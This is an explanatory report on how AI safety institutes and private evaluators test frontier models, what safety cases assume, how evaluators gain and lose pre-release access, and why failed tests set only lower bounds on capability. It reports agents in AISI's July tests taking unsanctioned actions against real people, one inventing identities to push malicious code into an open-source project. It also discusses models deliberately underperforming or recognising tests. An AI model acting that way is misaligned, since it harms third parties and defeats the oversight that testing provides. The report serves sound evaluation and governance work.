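# Can AI safety institutes challenge developers' safety claims? Testing, access and powers after incidents

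## Safety institutes, safety cases and the assumptions inside them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems or acting outside human control. The first opened in late 2023. Private evaluators, which are non-government organisations, run similar tests. The term "external evaluator" covers both groups but excludes the developer's own staff. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google argue that their models are safe enough to use and release, and some now want to present that argument as a safety case, a document that engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to write. Any such argument rests on assumptions, and whether an outsider can challenge them depends on what the developer lets the outsider see and test, and on whether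 the developer has to answer questions.

### Who does the checking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release but has no power to stop a release. In *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2025), told Parliament that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers and had tested more than 30. In January 2026 an MP asked him what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI judged a serious risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Narayan (2026) cited the Procurement Act 2023, which lets the government keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and existing law on chemical and biological incidents. He named no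 power to keep the model off the market. AISI does not approve models either, and it has not claimed the power to approve or ban them. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff called the science "too nascent" for them to certify a system as safe.

AISI can tell people what it found. It assesses safeguards (the measures meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse) and suggests improvements to the developer, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*. It also informs ministers. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings help companies decide about deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, considers this too little. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute called for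 a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. Narayan defended the voluntary system the next month but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). When he announced further plans in the autumn, the Ada Lovelace Institute's Nuala Polo saw "no new regulatory power" in them, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

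The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI is not a regulator either, and it tests models under agreements with developers, the earliest of which, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. The US government does have a kind of informal weight that the British one lacks, because the companies are American. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to the Politico report retold in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. (AISI was testing the latest models again by October, as Narayan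 says in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.)

The European Commission's AI Office has legal authority to supervise how companies that offer general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. It can demand information from these companies and fine them if they don't provide it. Developers don't need its permission to release a model, but legal duties still lead them to publish documents about their practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" explaining how its practices fit the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

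Private evaluators have no public powers. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, gets inside access to a company only on terms the company accepts. It has gained influence partly through its ideas. METR says it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Such a policy is a developer's published protocol for keeping the risks of its strongest models acceptable, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve of them. Institutes also work with private evaluators. In 2024 AISI began joint research on safety cases with Apollo Research and Redwood Research, two organisations that study deceptive or uncontrolled AI systems.

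### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim is what the developer wants to establish, the evidence is whatever supports it, such as test results or expert judgement, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough for the claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, emphasise the argument most. On their account, test results alone are not a safety case, nor is a checklist of good practices the developer followed, because both leave the reader to work out why they show that the system is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as requiring an argument that is "defensible" as well as structured.

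A safety case has to make a claim about outcomes. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer sets out to show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer also has to state the conditions under which the argument holds, meaning who can use the model, through what interface, and with which safeguards running. The sketch includes a margin for the improvements that users will get out of the same model over the following year with better prompts and tools. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, since the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

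Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to prescribe design rules. They turned to safety cases after a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s suggested that companies could obey every rule without thinking hard about whether the whole plant was safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics have long complained that a safety case can give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write and review.

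In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that developers could base a safety case for the models of that time on inability, using tests to show that a model could not do something dangerous. They would then not have to prove that the model would choose not to do it or that safeguards would stop it. The institute thought full safety cases were not yet possible for much more capable models, so it planned "sketches" instead, which are partial arguments detailed enough for others to find flaws in.

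### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a weapon. The evidence is a test of 200 questions about the difficult steps. Experts consulted by the developer judge that a model is of no real use to a novice unless it answers at least 100 of them correctly. The model answers 31 correctly, gets 79 wrong and declines to answer 90. The developer concludes that the model cannot help a novice because 31 is far below 100.

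The conclusion of this argument depends on the assumption that the test drew out the model's full ability. The 90 refusals make that doubtful, because a model trained to refuse a question may still know the answer. If it knows all 90 answers, someone who gets past the refusals could get up to 121 correct answers, which is above the threshold.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the tested model is the one released. Suppose the developer ran the test in March, trained the model for six more weeks, connected it to web search and released it in May. The score of 31 would then be for the March version, and nobody would have a score for the version that was released.

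The assumption that the graders marked every answer correctly matters less. It is surely false, but the score would reach 100 only if they had wrongly failed 69 of the 79 answers they marked as wrong. A handful of mistakes would not change the conclusion, so a reviewer with limited time should check other assumptions.

Safety engineers call a specific doubt of this sort a defeater. It undermines a step of the argument unless the developer answers it. An example is "The model refused 90 questions and nobody tested whether it knew the answers." "Tests are sometimes wrong" is too vague to be a defeater, because no answer could settle it.

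### The assumptions that evaluations need

In *Declare and Justify*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out to list the premises that developers tend to leave unstated. They start from the procedure that developers' policies describe. The developer works out how a model could do harm, designs proxy tasks (safer stand-ins for the dangerous activity), tries to get the model to perform them, and holds the model back if it succeeds. If the developer cannot get the model to perform the tasks, the developer concludes that the model is unable to do so. For a model that already exists, that conclusion depends on three assumptions.

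The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways to do harm. They must also have chosen valid proxies, the tasks tested in place of the dangerous act. Failure at a proxy rules out the dangerous act only if nobody could carry out that act without being able to do the proxy. If there is another route to the weapon that needs none of the tested knowledge, a low score doesn't rule it out. Finally, the evaluators must have elicited the model's abilities adequately, which means putting enough effort into prompts, tools, computing power and repeated attempts to bring out the most the model can do.

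Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all of these assumptions, at least in principle, when the threat is human misuse. The evaluators only have to match what a malicious person could manage, and the developer can give them an advantage over that person, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. Human ability is not a sufficient benchmark for a model that acts on its own, because the model might find routes that no person would think of. It might also deliberately do badly on the test, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions in this case. AISI was also cautious about elicitation when it described its early testing. Its staff tried better prompts, extra training, added software tools and attempts to break the safeguards, but still thought they had "a long way to go" before they could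 claim to be close to the most a determined user could achieve.

Developers also want to stop before they build a dangerous model, which means inferring what the next model will do from what this one does. They look for precursor abilities, lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart count seven further assumptions in that inference:

- Developers have foreseen the threats that the next models will pose. This may become defensible for misuse, though threat modelling is too young for it now.
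- The proxy tasks really measure the precursor abilities.
- The precursors have to come first. A model will probably learn simple programming before it can write code with a subtle hidden flaw, but nobody has a general method for establishing such an order.
- Evaluators have elicited the precursors in full.
- Enough additional computing power separates the precursor from the danger that periodic tests will catch the one before the other arrives. The two could also arrive together.
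- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as the amount of computation. This looks feasible if developers have to report honestly.
- Forecasts from all this are accurate. Forecasters have no track record yet, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts review the justifications, and that development halt where the justifications fall short. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". This rule is much more drastic than it first appears. If nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for models that act on their own, a regulator who applied the rule as written would stop the development of such systems, and better paperwork would not be enough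 to restart it. Anyone who finds that too severe can still use the list of assumptions as questions that a developer should be able to answer.

The list is also incomplete, as its authors acknowledge. It omits the second assumption on which the invented example depends, that the tested model is the released one. Checking this is mostly a matter of record-keeping rather than evaluation science. AISI's early lessons touch on the issue by giving three reasons to test again, which are a significant model update, a new tool and the option for customers to train the model further.

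### Safety cases in developers' policies

A frontier safety policy applies to a whole company, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues explain that a developer can't make a safety case just by showing that it followed its own policy. It must also show why following the policy makes the system safe enough. Developers have taken some steps towards this. In 2024 AISI noted that Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for its more dangerous future models, and that Google DeepMind's framework mentioned a safety case that a team of mock attackers would validate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in force since February 2026, relies on risk reports, in which the company sets out the risks of its models and why it judges them acceptable. These reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases but have a looser structure, so a reader may have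 to work out which premises the conclusions depend on.

OpenAI went further in a statement of 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for "structured safety documentation" to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks). OpenAI said the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it described as an "aspirational north star". The change in timing still matters, because the argument would have to be ready during training, well before there is a finished model to release.

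Under the guidelines, a colleague from outside the training team would write a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and the team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each hold a veto, and auditors would get enough access to verify what the document says, according to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names as reviewers the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board, which provide a real check on the training team but not an external one.

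### Three ways to challenge an assumption

An outsider who doubts a premise can check it, produce evidence against it, or compel the developer to justify it, and these three options require very different resources.

An evaluator would check whether the 200-question test drew out the model's full ability by training the model to stop refusing and running the questions again. A score of 35 would support the developer's claim, though only for that method of elicitation, and a score of 115 would invalidate the safety case. The evaluator would check that the tested model is the released one by comparing a digital fingerprint of the March model's files with that of the model now serving customers. Both checks require the developer to grant access, because it holds the unrestricted model and the files. AISI, CAISI and METR can run such checks only as far as their agreements allow.

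Evidence against an assumption can come from anybody. A customer who finds a phrasing that gets 110 correct answers out of the released model has refuted the safety case, even without reading it. An accident can also refute it. One success is enough to disprove the claim that the model cannot help, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove it. This evidence also tends to arrive after release, when the harm that the safety case was supposed to rule out may already be under way.

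Only a law can compel a developer to answer questions about its safety tests. METR or AISI may ask which version of a model the developer tested and what it changed afterwards, but the developer may ignore them. The AI Office can impose a penalty for not answering. A compelled answer may still be wrong or incomplete, so somebody has to be able to judge it. Compulsion works best for facts the developer already has, such as the test date and the model version. It cannot establish a model's full ability if the developer never measured it.

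## How evaluators get access before release, and how they lose it

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The terms of access set which version of the model they get, how long they can test it, and which safeguards are running, all of which affect what they can check. The terms also set what they may publish afterwards.

### The stages of an engagement

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators usually get access under a bespoke contract whose terms the public rarely sees. It adds that developers can "substantially influence" the timing and scope of an assessment and what the evaluator publishes from it.

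The developer then supplies a model, typically a late snapshot that it may keep adjusting until launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. They want evaluators to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. In the invented example of the 200-question test, a finding about the March version would have lapsed as soon as the developer resumed training. A voluntary agreement also has to specify whether evaluators get the bare model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. eWEEK points out that a legal testing duty would have to specify this too.

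Tests with a model's safeguards on show what a customer could get out of the product, while tests with them off come closer to showing what the model can do. In July 2026 AISI ran cyber tests with the developers' classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests) switched off. eWEEK cautions that such results say little directly about ordinary commercial use. The tests are also risky. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions that AISI had not sanctioned, some of them against real people. Testing can also stop because the evaluator isn't ready for the model. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after these runs, and resumed most testing around 1 October, once it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs live, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

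Contracts may specify how many days evaluators get, but the public rarely learns the number. AISI's July runs took four days, from the 25th to the 28th, not counting the time needed to design the tasks and read the results. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late August, shortly before its public release in early September, judging by a government statement in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The statement gives no start date. If findings arrive in the last week before release, a developer can still tighten a classifier or limit who gets the model, but it probably can't retrain the model without delaying the launch.

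The developer usually sees the findings first, largely so that it can fix problems. Brundage and colleagues think companies should get a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers may also be able to read the evaluator's prompts, unless the agreement rules that out. This matters because models can learn a test that circulates widely. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI, gave this risk as a reason for governments to have their own unpublished tests.

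Evaluators don't always control the publication of their findings. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Governments also withhold information about testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested. When AISI has published no result for a model, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it never had access or tested the model without publishing the result.

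### What each level of access makes checkable

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model, and a claim that is easy to check with more access can be impossible to check with less.

| What the evaluator gets | A claim the evaluator can then check |
|---|---|
| Queries only: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers | Customers who ask for help with a weapon get a refusal |
| Partial internals: for example a version without safeguards, or permission to train the model further | The model lacks the knowledge and isn't merely declining to share it |
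| Full internals: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computations inside it | The model does not process a test differently from real use |
| Documents and staff: training records, test logs, interviews | The developer ran no other tests with worse results |

In the 200-question example, an evaluator would need partial access to get past the 90 refusals. But even full access to the model would not reveal that the developer had also run a second test and left it out because it disliked the score. To find that out, someone has to read the logs or talk to the people who ran the test.

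The third row is the least certain. An evaluator with the weights can look for signs that a model recognises a test, but nobody can yet interpret a model's computations well enough to be sure that the signs are absent. The weights are also what a developer least wants to lose. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as letting a few members of the audit team view sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

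Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues equate the first level with the best current practice, so even a good evaluation today relies a fair amount on the developer's word. They recommend the second level, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the upper two infeasible for now.

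### The American agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had been supplying versions with reduced safeguards. That total doesn't show how many of the evaluations took place before release, how long each lasted or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

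The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This should let testers use government secrets, such as details of real weapons or weaknesses in military networks, that they could not use in an ordinary test. But few people can then check their work. The public lacks the clearance to see why a model failed, and the developer's own staff may lack it too.

In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. This framework is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

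The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. One director lasted days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Although it has a better claim than AISI to access American models, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

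### How AISI lost access and got it back

The voluntary system in Britain had shown gaps before. Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing. By May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried by reports that the institute could not get access to some of them before release. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, according to WiredGov. The refusal in January 2026 to give a running commentary was close to the opposite of what Clark had wanted.

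According to eWEEK, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI already received early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Less than eight weeks later, AISI no longer had early access to Anthropic's models.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. AISI did not get the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations did. ITPro describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. American policy was as much a part of the background as company policy. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect kept foreign users from them. To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government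 more early access.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, addressed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee responsible for business and technology. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This meant Anthropic had not singled AISI out. He also noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, ITPro reports. The letter did not establish why Anthropic had excluded organisations outside the US, and Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by NDTV Profit.

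On 24 September, Politico reported the White House request that American testing come first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with AISI's testing of Astra a month earlier, unless the Americans had already finished testing Astra. Neither government has explained the discrepancy.

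A request to let the US test first may in practice have the same effect as a ban. If American testing lasts until launch day, the institute next in line cannot test the model before release. The request concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

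After British ministers lobbied, Narayan announced in his speech on 12 October that AISI would "retain access" to the most powerful models before release and was already evaluating the latest generation. He credited talks at the United Nations in New York and a gathering of AI developers that the King had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Telegraph had broken the news about access a day earlier. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which fits the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It was 41 days if measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the minister's speech.

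It is unclear what access AISI regained. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't list the others or announce that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. On how long the arrangement might last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

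### Does dependence on goodwill soften the findings?

AISI depends on developers for access to their next models, which gives it a reason to go easy on the current ones. Private evaluators have admitted to feeling this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

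There is much less evidence about government testers. AISI's account of its July tests is probably the best evidence that they don't soften their findings. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. One of those agents invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. No company would want that published. But the accident happened in AISI's own tests and affected real people, so AISI could hardly have stayed silent. Stronger evidence would be an embarrassing result that AISI published when it could have withheld it.

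Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about four weeks after that account appeared. Nothing in the reporting connects the two events, and the exclusion of every organisation outside the US is enough to explain the decision. But staff at an institute could still soften their findings simply because they think they might be punished for them.

Softening would also be difficult to detect from outside, because it would require comparing what AISI told a developer in private with what it published, and only AISI and the developer have both. In a letter released on 30 November, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. This warning is blunt, but it doesn't show whether AISI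 softens its findings about particular developers, because it applies to the whole industry and so gives no single developer much reason to shut AISI out.

Defenders of the voluntary system argue, with some justification, that trust gets evaluators more than a law would. Developers have given CAISI models with weakened safeguards and let AISI test with the cyber classifiers off, though no statute required them to. A company under legal compulsion might provide only what the narrowest reading of the statute requires. Tests of the most dangerous abilities also go better when the developer's engineers are willing to explain why something doesn't work.

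This argument is plausible, though unproven, for the depth of access, but it doesn't hold for reliability, as the events of September showed. A country could also use both law and voluntary agreement, with the law guaranteeing a minimum, such as access to the model itself for a fixed number of weeks before release, and deeper access left to agreement. One drawback is that developers might become more guarded with an institute if its findings could reach a regulator with the power to stop a launch.

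A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing probably wouldn't have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Such a law would most naturally apply to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. The law would have more force for a model like Opus 5.5 if its developer wanted British customers, because the developer would then have to accept British testing or give up the British market. If the American government told the developer to refuse testing, it would face conflicting demands from the two governments.

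Government testers may want to please their political superiors as well as developers. Associated Press reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead to muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will work under two White House officials who have been co-managing the centre for about six months. One of the two is Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office reportedly also made the request to keep models from AISI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of "commercial or political influence", and a tester working under White House officials would struggle to meet the political part of that standard.

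AISI has a milder version of the problem. It published its November letter because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to do so on the afternoon he was giving evidence to MPs about AI, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government wanted that warning made public, but an institute that publishes at ministers' request might find it awkward to publish against their wishes.

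### Which laws require outside testing before release

The EU comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but leaves open whether outsiders take part. Companies can also sign the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for the most serious risks, in addition to their own testing.

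The Code lets a signatory go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through assessment. The second is when the signatory searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

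Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but both could come to apply often. The first requires a developer to judge how safe its new model is compared with an old one, which is the sort of judgement that outside testing is supposed to check. The second applies when evaluators are scarce, which is likely while the field is young. Even when neither exception applies, the developer appoints the evaluator, which need not be a government institute.

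In the United States, no federal law requires outside testing before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related laws this autumn. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November Newsom released expert recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. His advisers also want the state to consider assigning evaluators to companies, so that companies no longer hire their own. This would address the soft pressure Saurous described better than any code of conduct could, because auditors would not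 have to worry about losing a client. These are still only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

Australia announced on 10 November that it would require developers of the most advanced models operating there to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce this. A parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). If that became law, a test by AISI could carry legal weight in Australia that it doesn't have in Britain.

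The debate in Britain has run for more than a year without producing a bill. On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory, and Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied on 8 July with a general promise of AI legislation. Pressure grew after the events of September 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It also acknowledged that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach.

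The committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and material changes to a system would trigger a new assessment. Keeping the regulator separate is a sensible attempt to preserve the trust that gets AISI access, although AISI would still supply evidence for decisions about which risks are acceptable.

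Some developers say they want rules of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators in the principles for legislation he published in November, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. On 30 November, Burnham made independent checks on developers one of four principles he wants the G20 countries to agree on in 2027. For now, he has offered AI companies AISI's help in evaluating their models, which they are free to decline.

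## What testing a model can and cannot establish

Even with unlimited access to a model, an evaluator can prove that it has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. If the model breaks into a test network, the evaluator knows it can do so, but if it fails, the evaluator knows only that it fails with the prompts, tools and computing power used in the test. Someone else may get better results. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. In the invented example of the 200-question test, the score of 31 means that the model can answer at least 31 of the questions.

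Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests of behaviour cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought them all out. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in a benchmark of security flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer who had relied on the 5% result to claim that the model was bad at this would have been wrong.

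Tests are therefore much better at refuting the claim "the model cannot do this" than at confirming it. Barnett and Thiergart don't think that failing to elicit a capability is, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems a little too pessimistic, because failure after weeks of work by skilled people is stronger evidence than failure after an afternoon, and a reviewer can ask how much work went in.

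Even for human misuse, where evaluators only have to outdo the attackers, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators do so today. The best-resourced attackers are states, whose abilities are classified. If the evaluators' advantage comes from having a version of the model without safety training, anyone who steals the model's weights can get the same advantage. A safety case that relies on this advantage therefore also needs an argument that nobody will steal the weights.

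### How computing power changes the score

Evaluators limit how long a model can work on a task, usually by capping the tokens (words or fragments of words) it can read and write. A low cap can lead them to underestimate what the model is able to do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI staff, measured this effect with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers raised the caps, often far above the usual level, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

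The gains depended heavily on the subject. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. On a medical benchmark and one of two software benchmarks, it was less than half a percentage point. All ten models that the team ran on 71 hacking challenges were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows where their scores would have levelled off.

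A score that does level off is more informative and is probably the best answer to Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism. If ten times the computing power adds almost nothing to the score, the developer has at least ruled out too little computing power as the reason the model failed. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score can also level off because of the test's setup, such as time limits or poor handling of a long working history.

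They also found that newer models usually score higher when the budget is large. An evaluator who uses a small, fixed budget therefore tends to underrate the newest model the most. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute knowingly does this, allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare models across years. Without that cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its measure of progress. The low cap makes sense for tracking a trend, but a developer should not quote the resulting scores in a safety case as the most its model can do.

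The software around a model also affects its test results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to late 2025, says that staff spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools they gave to a leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With their best software, staff also needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach a success rate of 25%, so an attacker with good software could make do with a small budget.

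AISI acknowledges that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't train a model further, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build special software for a model. Any one of these limits means that a developer can't treat a low AISI score as proof that a model is incapable of something.

### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Even if an evaluator has solved all these problems, runs a model 60 times on a dangerous task, and sees it fail every time, the model might still have a small chance of success on each run. A model with a true success rate of 4.9% would fail all 60 runs in about one in 20 such experiments. At the usual 95% confidence level, the evaluator can therefore rule out success rates above 4.9% but not lower ones.

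After *n* independent runs without a success, the highest success rate *p* that the evaluator cannot rule out at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This rate is close to 3/*n*. Ten runs without a success cannot rule out a rate of about 26%. Lowering the limit below 1% takes 299 such runs, and lowering it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Whether 4.9% is low enough depends on whether an attacker can try again. Someone who can make 60 attempts with a model that succeeds 4.9% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success. Even at a rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. Retrying is easy if the task is to find a flaw in a program on the attacker's own computer. It is riskier if each failure sets off an alarm in the target's network, so the success rate of a single attempt matters more in that case.

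The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If a tool in the test environment is broken, all 60 runs may fail for the same reason, and the evaluator learns little more from them than from one run. If the 60 runs consist of ten runs on each of six tasks, the evaluator learns a fair amount about those six tasks but much less about a seventh.

Testing alone cannot establish some claims, however well the evaluator runs the test. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case aimed to show that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in ten million per year. Showing by testing alone that a model succeeds at a task less than once in ten million attempts would take about 30 million runs without a success. A developer making such a claim has to combine test results with other arguments, for example about how few people would attempt the attack and how many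 other obstacles they would face.

### AISI's simulated network attack

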